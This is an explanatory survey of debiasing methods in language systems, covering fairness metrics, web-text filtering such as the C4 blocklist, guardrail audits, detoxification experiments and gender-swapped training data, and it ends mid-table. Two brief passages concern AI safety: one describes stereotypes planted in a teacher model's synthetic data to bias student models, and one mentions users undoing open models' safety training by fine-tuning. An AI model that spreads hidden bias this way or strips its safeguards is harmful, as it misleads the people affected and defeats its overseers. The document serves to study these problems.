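# Debiasing methods across the NLP pipeline: data filtering, training constraints and output constraints

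## What bias means in language systems, and where developers can act on it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with reading, sorting, translating and writing human language. Most NLP software now learns from large collections of text written by people, and it picks up the social prejudices in that text. Debiasing methods aim to reduce those prejudices in the software's output. Developers can apply them to the text before the software learns from it, to the learning process, or to the output itself.

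### How developers build a language system, and how bias gets in

Developers start by collecting text. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, this means web pages, books and other writing, up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). For a narrower system, such as a program that flags abusive comments, they collect examples and attach the right answer, or label, to each.

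The next stage is training. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. A classifier learns to reproduce the labels, while a chatbot's language model learns to predict the next token. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern for large models as pre-training on broad data, followed by adaptation to particular uses. The adaptation may be fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, or reinforcement learning, in which answers are scored and training favours the high-scoring ones.

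The finished model then produces outputs. A classifier returns a label or a score. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and a step called decoding turns those probabilities into text.

Bias can enter at any of these points. In one English–German text collection that Yang and colleagues cite, the masculine "der Ingenieur" was 75 times as common as the feminine "die Ingenieurin", so a translation model that learns from such text will tend to use the masculine form when an engineer's gender is unstated. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways that data can introduce bias. The sample may leave out some groups, or the labels may be poor stand-ins for what developers want to know, and even carefully collected data reflects society's inequalities.

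The training procedure adds problems of its own. A loss that counts every example equally puts little pressure on the model to perform well for small groups. If speakers of some dialect wrote 2% of the examples, a classifier can get all of those wrong and still reach 98% accuracy. Decoding can also add bias. If a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% in a sentence about a doctor, decoding that always picks the likelier word produces "he" every time. This is one way a system can end up more skewed than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification.

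The last stages are testing and deployment. In testing, an average score can hide a gap between groups, and there are also disputes over whether the popular bias benchmarks measure what they should. In deployment, a program that ranks job applicants for a human reader carries different risks from one that rejects them without human review.

### Social bias and the harms it does

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats people of different social groups, when the context does not justify that difference. Language identification software, for instance, misclassifies African-American English as non-English more often than it does standard American English. Gallegos and colleagues reserve the term for disparities that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, gender, religion or nationality, by which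 people should not be unfairly distinguished.

Researchers commonly sort the damage into two kinds:

- Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, or from leaving the group out. A chatbot that answers "I'm sorry to hear that" to a man who has just mentioned being an autistic father does this sort of harm.
- Allocative harm (many authors write "allocational") comes from how a system distributes jobs, loans or services. A CV screener that ranks women below equally qualified men, and so costs them interviews, does this sort.

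Representational harms can lead to allocative harms, but researchers have often assumed this link without testing it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in NLP and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, while only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A typical paper would study stereotypes inside a model and justify the work by hypothetical effects on CV filtering. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms are bad enough in their own right to justify the work.

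They also found the same label applied to different behaviours. "Racial bias" could mean that a model placed African-American names nearer to unpleasant words, or that a toxicity classifier (a model that scores text for rude, hateful or abusive language) gave higher scores to tweets in African-American English. The first concerns people mentioned in a text and the second concerns people who write it, so a method that repairs one may do nothing for the other.

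"Bias" has an older, purely statistical meaning as well, and the two are easy to confuse. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives the textbook version, the expected value of an estimate minus the true value:

Bias = E[estimate] − true value

Bias in the statistical sense is systematic error, and the term involves no moral judgement. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concept of algorithmic bias, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs too high on the wall. Short people cannot reach it, so the survey will overestimate average height however many people sign.

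A dataset can be free of statistical bias and still be socially biased. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the example of crime data, which can match the official crime rate exactly and still reflect social choices, including what to define as a crime. Conversely, a translation model that rendered half of all engineers as women would be a statistically biased estimate of the German text it learned from, and some developers would want it because it departs from that text.

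### Three places to intervene

At the data stage, before training begins, developers remove texts, add new ones or give some examples more weight. At the training stage, they change how the model learns its parameters, for example by adding a penalty to the loss. At the output stage, they change how the trained model produces answers or edit the answers afterwards.

Gallegos and colleagues use a scheme with four categories, which splits the output stage according to whether the method reaches inside the model.

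| Stage | Category in Gallegos and colleagues | What changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Pre-processing | Training texts, labels, weights on examples | The dataset, and the means to train on it |
| Training | In-training | The loss, the model's design, the parameters | A trainable model and enough computing power |
| Output | Intra-processing | Decoding, or the workings of a finished model, without further training | The model's internals or its next-token probabilities |
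| Output | Post-processing | The finished text or label | The outputs alone |

Gallegos and colleagues count changes to a prompt (the text a user or developer feeds to the model) as pre-processing, because a prompt is an input and doesn't change the model's parameters. But an instruction such as "avoid stereotypes" is added to the prompt of a finished chatbot, so by timing it belongs to the output stage. It also needs far less access than other pre-processing methods, since anyone who can type into the chatbot can try it.

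Which methods are practical depends largely on a developer's access to the model. The company that builds a model can work at all three stages. Someone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune it or change its decoding, but cannot undo the original choice of pre-training text. A business that rents a model over the internet may be able to change only the prompt and the finished answer, and these businesses are often the ones making decisions about jobs or loans.

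### Three ways to measure fairness

To know whether a method worked, developers need a number. Three measures come up often, and they share some notation:

- A is the protected attribute, here women or men.
- Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for a qualified applicant.
- Ŷ is the system's decision, with Ŷ = 1 for an invitation to interview.

**Demographic parity** holds when the system selects the same share of each group:

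P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)

**The true-positive-rate gap** looks only at people who deserve a positive decision, and compares how often each group's members get one:

Gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the case of a zero gap "equal opportunity".

Here are invented results for two screening programs that each judge the same 20 applicants.

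| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Qualified applicants | 6 | 4 |
| **Screener 1:** qualified people invited | 4 | 4 |
| Unqualified people invited | 1 | 1 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 5/10 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% |
| True-positive rate | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% |
| **Screener 2:** qualified people invited | 6 | 4 |
| Unqualified people invited | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all applicants invited | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% |
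| True-positive rate | 6/6 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |

Screener 1 satisfies demographic parity exactly, but it rejects two qualified women and no qualified men, a true-positive-rate gap of 33 percentage points. Screener 2 makes no mistakes, so it has no such gap, but it misses parity by 20 points.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on both grounds. It allows an employer to choose well in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the same share of each is selected, and it can rule out a perfect predictor. An employer could meet both measures here by inviting all ten qualified people plus two unqualified men. That would bring each group's invitation rate to 60%, but it would favour unqualified men over unqualified women.

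The true-positive-rate gap is measured against Y, so it does not detect bias in Y itself. If "qualified" means "past managers rated this person highly", and the managers were prejudiced, a model with a gap of zero reproduces their prejudice. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) make this argument about policing in *Counterfactual Fairness*. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, offenders there are more likely to be arrested, and equal true-positive rates on arrest records do not correct for that.

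**Counterfactual fairness**, their alternative, concerns the individual. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's observed features and U for unobserved background factors. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and letting everything it causes change too. An analyst first infers from the evidence what U probably is for this person, then sets A to a′ and works out the new prediction. The equation must hold for every decision y and every alternative group a′.

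The analyst cannot tell from the hiring table whether either screener passes, because the table records only what happened. Answering that question requires a causal model, which Kusner and colleagues illustrate with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour overcharges members of that race, even though its formula does not include race. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the formula removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then separate taste in cars from aggression. Hiding a protected attribute from a model therefore does not guarantee fairness.

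Nobody has a full causal model of how people write, so NLP researchers use a cruder test: swap the words that mark a group and see whether the score moves. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, require that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the model's score for a text, x′ is the same text after the swap, and ε is a small tolerance. One toxicity classifier failed badly, with a score of 98% for "Some people are gay" and 2% for "Some people are straight".

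The test is easy to run but limited. A one-word swap cannot turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple". Sometimes the two scores should differ. Garg and colleagues point out, for example, that "That's so gay" is a common insult online and "That's so straight" is not. Passing the test also does not imply equal error rates between groups, or vice versa.

### Which differences count as unfair

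The choice between these measures is partly a moral one, because people can agree on every fact in a case and still disagree about whether a predictor is discriminatory. Hardt and colleagues say that a perfect predictor of who will repay a loan can "hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches what happens. Kusner and colleagues disagree. If prejudiced employers keep members of some group out of work, more of that group will default on their loans, and a bank that predicts this correctly passes on the employers' prejudice.

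*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces such disagreements to a prior belief. Saying that an outcome should not depend on a sensitive trait assumes a moral commitment to equity. Under the opposing "what you see is what you get" view, the data fairly represent real differences between people, and those differences are legitimate grounds for unequal outcomes.

The same split appears in language generation. Gallegos and colleagues hold that no universal specification of fairness exists, and they list several that cannot all be met. One requires a word such as "nurse" to be equally likely in text about women and text about men, while another requires its likelihood for each group to match a reference dataset. If most nurses in that dataset are women, the two requirements conflict and a developer has to choose between them.

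People also disagree about which groups to compare. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers on languages other than English and found that researchers in Sweden and South Korea had combined race with ethnicity and nationality in one category because they thought race was less central to their societies. Other researchers had to add caste, which the English-language tests they started from did not cover.

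## Filtering web text before training: the C4 blocklist and its successors

Developers can first address bias when they choose the training text. Most of a large language model's pre-training text comes from the web, and there is too much of it for people to read, so developers use automatic filters to remove unwanted text. These filters mostly target obscenity, abuse or bad writing, and any effect on social bias is a by-product. The best-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Colin Raffel and colleagues built in 2020 and used to train the language model T5.

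### How the C4 filter works

Raffel and colleagues started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, list the main rules they applied to it:

- Delete any line that does not end in closing punctuation, or that has fewer than three words.
- Delete any page with fewer than five sentences, or with the "Lorem ipsum" text that designers use as filler.
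- Delete any page that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English.
- Delete any page that contains even one word from a blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

The blocklist was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. The rule ignores context, so it removes a clinic's page on sexual health along with a pornographic one.

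Dodge and colleagues published versions of the corpus with and without the blocklist step, which makes its effect easy to isolate.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every filter (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the corpus's pages but 21% of its tokens. The deleted pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, and the surviving ones about 430. A rule that deletes a page for a single match tends to remove longer pages, because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

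### What the blocklist removed

To see what the deleted pages were about, Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion and infant care.

They then tested 22 expressions that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "woman". For each they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and deletion:

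PMI = log [ P(term and deletion) / (P(term) × P(deletion)) ]

PMI is zero if pages with the term are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientation, above all "lesbian" and "gay", scored highest, well ahead of words for race or ethnicity. PMI ranks the terms but does not measure the share of pages removed, and Dodge and colleagues do not report that share for each term. They read a sample of 50 deleted pages by hand. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, compared with 36% of those that mentioned "gay". These pages covered subjects such as same-sex marriage. Most of the deletions were therefore of the kind that the filter's designers intended.

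Dodge and colleagues calculated actual removal rates by dialect. To classify the pages, they used a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data on race. The program estimates how closely a text resembles the English of different groups, and they assigned each page to the category with the highest probability.

| Dialect category | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
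|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of C4's pages fell into the White-aligned category and 0.07% into the African American one.

The 42% is the removal rate for pages that a program classified as resembling African American tweets, and later work suggests that many of those pages are not in the dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same program to C4 and had three native speakers of African American Language (their preferred name for the dialect) judge 1,054 of the texts it picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

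The direction of the effect seems sound, though. Deas and colleagues also counted grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and all of them were rarer after the blocklist was applied.

The annotators also found some benefit from filtering, judging texts from the unfiltered version to be stereotyping, or unsuitable for a chatbot to produce, more often than texts from C4. They still judged 28.9% of the C4 texts unsuitable and 24.5% stereotyping, partly because writers had disguised listed words with asterisks or odd spellings. The annotators agreed with one another about stereotyping no more than chance would predict, so the 24.5% figure deserves little weight.

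### The main kinds of filter

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text. To find out what developers do in practice, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filters into eight types. Four of them matter most here:

- **Blocklists** delete any text that contains a listed word. Besides C4's list there is one derived from Hatebase, a collection of slurs.
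- **Toxicity classifiers** become filters when developers delete every text that scores above a threshold. A widely used one is Perspective API, from the Google-linked company Jigsaw. The makers of Dolma, an open corpus, trained their own on labelled online comments.
- **Quality classifiers** learn to tell trusted text, such as Wikipedia articles, from random web pages. Developers then delete the pages that resemble the trusted text least, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.
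- **URL lists** name whole websites to leave out. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, report that the makers of the FineWeb corpus and of Meta's Llama 3 used them. They work best against pornography, and miss abuse on ordinary sites.

The other four types are using only established sources, following links that people have recommended, involving human evaluators, and applying an internal "safety policy" that the developer does not specify. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering for harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that disclosure worsened over time, as developers shifted their focus to making models safe after pre-training.

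Unlike a word list, a classifier can take context into account, but it makes other errors. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on scanned historical documents and found that it gave higher scores to text with many capital letters. It also scored text too high when it contained words such as "fear" and "army". A word list that included "bitch" would also wrongly flag historical text, since in one collection of old newspapers the word always referred to a dog or another animal.

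Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same web text. The tool profanity-check, which an earlier team had used on the corpus The Pile, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who picks one of these classifiers is therefore also choosing which harms to remove, probably without knowing it.

### Whose names the filters remove

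Stranisci and Hardmeier then measured whose names the filters removed. They drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot and identified mentions of people who have Wikipedia entries, about 128,000 per sample. They sorted these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

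| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

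OpenWebText is a collection of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up.

The C4 blocklist removed sentences naming women nearly twice as often as sentences naming men. Part of the gap comes from the filter removing sexual content, as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the full sample. For men, the occupations in the removed mentions were similar to those in the full sample.

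The quality filters had the opposite effect, removing more mentions of men. They also removed far more text, so in a corpus built with both kinds of filter, the quality filter would probably determine the final balance between mentions of men and women. Given these numbers, the usual focus on blocklists in discussions of filtering and bias seems misplaced.

Quality filters also do little to remove abuse. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept at least 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The filter based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text, the second by about a quarter.

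All of this concerns people well known enough to have a Wikipedia entry, not sentences about "immigrants" or "trans people" in general, or who wrote the text. Deas and colleagues provide better evidence on authorship. They tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, and two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

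They also looked at 12 public corpora and found the dialect scarce in all of them. It made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Filters are only part of the cause. Most of the 16 filters favored transcripts of real conversation over song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts exist online for developers to collect.

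### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

A chatbot's developer often screens text twice, with a filter before training and with a guardrail when the chatbot is in use. A guardrail is a separate model that checks what users type and what the chatbot answers. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, using Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. They tested four filters (the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and a classifier called HateBERT) and three guardrails (Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic MD-Judge).

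| Percentage of sentences flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The Hatebase list showed the opposite pattern, with 5.7% for cisgender mentions and 3.5% for transgender mentions, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

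Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The blocklist therefore catches about three-quarters of the flagged sentences about transgender people, not three-quarters of all sentences about them.

The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Two of the guardrails agreed fairly well with the C4 blocklist, which is mostly sexual vocabulary. If web pages mention transgender people and women in sexual contexts more often than they do cisgender people and men, all four systems would flag sentences about transgender people and women more often, even without reacting to the group's name. The flag rates cannot distinguish this explanation from prejudice in the systems, but the model loses the same sentences from its training data either way.

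The most extreme result was for sentences that mentioned Central America or its people. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. By comparison, Llama-Guard's rate for other regions was 26.2%.

A few pages that repeat one sexual phrase could produce a pattern like this. The regional analysis uses 9,975 sentences across 17 regions and includes any region with at least 50 sentences. Its confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they would not widen if most of the sentences came from a few pages. The Central American figures are weak evidence of how these systems treat the region unless the pattern holds when counted by page.

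Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would delete, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as one on how to examine a wart, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

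Those percentages rest on the judgments of two students from one research group, who cannot represent the public or the groups concerned. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance because both usually chose to keep the sentence. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was a moderate 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues had also chosen the 500 sentences to include extra cases where filters and guardrails disagreed. One would expect people to overrule a machine more often in such borderline cases, so the true share of needless deletions may be well below 88.5%.

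All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge classed as toxic or as harmful portrayals.

### What filtering did to the models

Counting the deleted pages does not show how removing them changes a model. The main experiments on this question date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then retrained it from scratch on versions of C4 without the pages that had high Perspective scores. They prompted each model with the openings of web texts and generated 25 continuations per opening. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 was toxic (scored above 0.5).

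| Highest score allowed in training | Pages kept | After a non-toxic opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (C4) | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Removing the most toxic 15% of pages achieved more than half of the available improvement on non-toxic prompts, and further filtering helped less per page removed. Perspective scored both the training pages and the models' output, which inflates the measured improvement. Human raters also found the detoxified models less toxic, but they often disagreed with the high scores Perspective still gave some outputs.

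Filtering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Welbl and colleagues found that the decline was largest for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, explain how this can happen. They worked on a finished model, GPT-2, rather than filtering pre-training text, and either fine-tuned it on non-toxic comments or steered its output during decoding. Every method that changed the model's predictions worsened them more on harmless tweets that were in African American English or contained words such as "gay" and "Muslim" than on harmless tweets in White-aligned English.

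Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labelled comments that all of these methods rely on. The people who label comments often don't know the dialect and mistake it for abuse. Abuse is also often aimed at minorities, so words for minorities are more common in toxic comments than in others. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat both the dialect and the words for minorities as signs of toxicity. A pre-training filter that uses such a classifier would make the same errors.

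Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text and found a trade-off between benchmark performance and the risk of toxic output. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that the abilities the filtered models lost included identifying toxic text. This matters to a company that wants to build a content moderator or guardrail on top of the model, since a model trained on little abusive text presumably learns less about how to recognise it.

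These experiments leave open whether removing toxic text reduces social bias, which is distinct from rudeness. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on very small models, which take little enough compute to train repeatedly. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful. Removing them all reduced measured bias significantly and hurt performance slightly. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the reduction was not merely due to having less text. This is the cleanest evidence that filtering can reduce bias, though the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

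### Bias that a filter does not catch

A filter checks each text separately, but much social bias shows up only in word frequencies across the whole corpus. For example, the masculine "der Ingenieur" ("the engineer") dominates in German text, but no single sentence containing it is offensive for that reason. Deleting every insult in the corpus would leave the masculine form as dominant as before.

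C4's filtered text may have contributed to bias in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5. Dodge and colleagues asked the model questions such as which of two women was a bad driver, without giving any information that would settle the answer. Its choices were favorable to "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and to "Arab" 37.0%. They then counted words with positive or negative associations in C4 paragraphs that contained either term. Positive words made up 73.2% of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". Dogde and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

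Developers now widely train models on text written by other models, and often regard it as cleaner than web text. To study this kind of text, Cho, Kim and colleagues, in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), gave a "teacher" model a stereotype about a group, for example that Muslims are dangerous, and had it write stories and code. They then deleted every example that mentioned the group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned "student" models on the rest.

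They measured the effect with BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. In the questions they used, the text does not contain the answer, so the only correct reply is "unknown". The score is

Bias score = s × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where s is the model's tendency to choose the stereotyped answer. After training on the stories, the average score across four stereotypes rose by 25.2 points for a Llama model, 19.5 for a Mistral model and 16.4 for an OLMo model. Code raised it by 7.9 points on average. Mathematical solutions had almost no effect, with a largest rise of 2.5.

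Cho and colleagues favour the explanation that the stereotype slightly shifts the teacher's word choices throughout its output. Each shift is too small to notice, so a content filter finds nothing to remove, but thousands of them push the student in the same direction. A writer has many free choices of wording in a story, some in code and hardly any in a worked sum.

The experiment shows what is possible under favourable conditions. The bias was deliberate, and the reported rises are each model's peak during training. The effect was weaker when teacher and student came from different model families, and bias scores fell when an ordinary teacher wrote the text. The students were also fine-tuned on the text, so the result may not hold when a few such stories are mixed into trillions of tokens of pre-training text.

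Cho and colleagues also tried a statistical check for whole datasets, based on whether telling a model to assume a stereotype makes the examples unusually probable. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones, but only one of the six datasets with a gender bias. A developer also has to know which stereotype to test for.

### What filtering offers that later methods do not

A company that runs its own chatbot can add a guardrail and keep it updated. The argument for filtering is strongest for models that anyone can download, because users can leave out the guardrail and undo safety training with further fine-tuning. Arnett and colleagues cite researchers who quickly undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama models this way. They conclude that safety work on open models has to start with the training text, since a user cannot easily bring back what a model never learned.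 If a filter wrongly deletes medical pages or text in a dialect, that knowledge is just as hard for a user to restore.

Arnett and colleagues propose deleting less text. They built a classifier called Celadon for public-domain books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. It rates each text from 0 to 3 on five scales, four for kinds of discrimination (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and one for violence. Mildly toxic texts stay in the corpus with a content warning, and another model rewrites the most toxic ones.

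Rewriting keeps more of the material but may not reduce bias much. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* used a large model to rewrite toxic sentences, which raised performance slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little. The paper suggests that the rewriting model may have added its own biases to the text, and the results on synthetic stories make this more plausible.

Filtering also leaves less text for training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best with no filter if they trained for long enough. Even pages with their words in random order helped the larger models, apparently because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together.

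Mohri and colleagues project that models trained on the whole of Common Crawl would overtake those trained on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Filtering for quality therefore still helps, but the advantage should shrink as computing budgets grow. They measured how well the models predicted text and answered benchmark questions, but not toxicity or bias. Their result strengthens the case against filtering for harm, but doesn't show whether the reduction in harm would justify the loss in performance.

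Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that training on toxic text gives a model a better internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove after pre-training. If that holds for large models, a company that keeps control of its chatbot would do better to filter less of the training text and correct the model more afterwards. A developer who publishes the model's parameters has less to gain from this approach, because people who download them can reverse the correction.

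## Gender-swapped training examples for pronoun resolution

Developers can add text to correct some of the imbalances that filters miss, such as too few mentions of female engineers. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training example with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she". Researchers developed it in 2018 for coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. For example, a program that extracts facts from news reports must identify whom "she" refers to.

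### The WinoBias test

To measure gender bias in this task, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built a test called WinoBias. It has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two occupations and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives an example, which has two versions:

- **Stereotypical:** "The developer argued with the designer because he did not like the design."
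- **Anti-stereotypical:** "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design."

The pronoun refers to the developer in both sentences, since designers seldom argue against their own designs. A system that relies on stereotypes will tend to resolve the first correctly but link "she" to the designer in the second.

Zhao and colleagues took the stereotypes from US labour statistics, in which women were 20% of developers and 54% of designers. They labelled each job by its majority gender, so "salesperson" (48% women) counts as a male job and "editor" (52%) as a female one.

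Resolving the pronoun in Type 1 sentences, like the pair above, requires knowledge of the world, while grammar is enough for Type 2 sentences. For example, in "The lawyer called the nurse and then paid him", "him" must refer to the nurse, because the sentence would use "himself" if it meant the lawyer.

The score is F1, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds, and has a maximum of 100. Zhao and colleagues tested a rule-based program, an older statistical system and a neural network. All three scored higher on the stereotypical sentences, by an average of 21.1 points. A system that closes this gap could still be biased in ways this test does not measure.

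The neural and statistical systems were trained on OntoNotes, a standard collection of labelled text. Over 80% of the people it refers to with "he" or "she" are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

WinoBias is still used for language models, though it suits them less well. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) points out that Type 2 sentences are easy for these models and that some Type 1 sentences lack the clues needed to determine the answer.

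### How the swap works

Zhao and colleagues created the extra training data in four steps:

1. Replace names with placeholders, so that "Obama" becomes "E2" throughout a document. Otherwise "John went to his house" would become "John went to her house".
2. Build a dictionary of gendered terms. Crowd workers rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and the researchers extracted rules such as "she" → "he" and "mother" → "father".
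3. Apply the rules to every matching word, and leave the labels as they are.
4. Train the system on the original and swapped versions together.

Step 1 turns "Susan Clark left her office after the lawyer called her" into "E1 E2 left her office after the lawyer called her." The first "her" is possessive and must become "his", while the second is an object and must become "him". A dictionary with only one entry for "her" would produce either "left him office" or "called his". Zhao and colleagues used software that identifies parts of speech to choose the right replacement, which gives "E1 E2 left his office after the lawyer called him." The label still links both pronouns to E1 E2.

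Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, developed the same idea independently and gave it its name. In their notation, a dataset D of texts x with labels y becomes

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

where c is the swap. Each text now appears with both genders and the same label, so the swapped words no longer help a model to predict the label.

### What swapping did to the scores

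The table gives F1 scores for the neural system. Debiased embeddings are lists of numbers representing words, adjusted to remove a gender component. The OntoNotes column measures accuracy on ordinary text.

| Training | OntoNotes | Type 1, stereotypical | Type 1, anti-stereotypical | Type 2, stereotypical | Type 2, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 67.7 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
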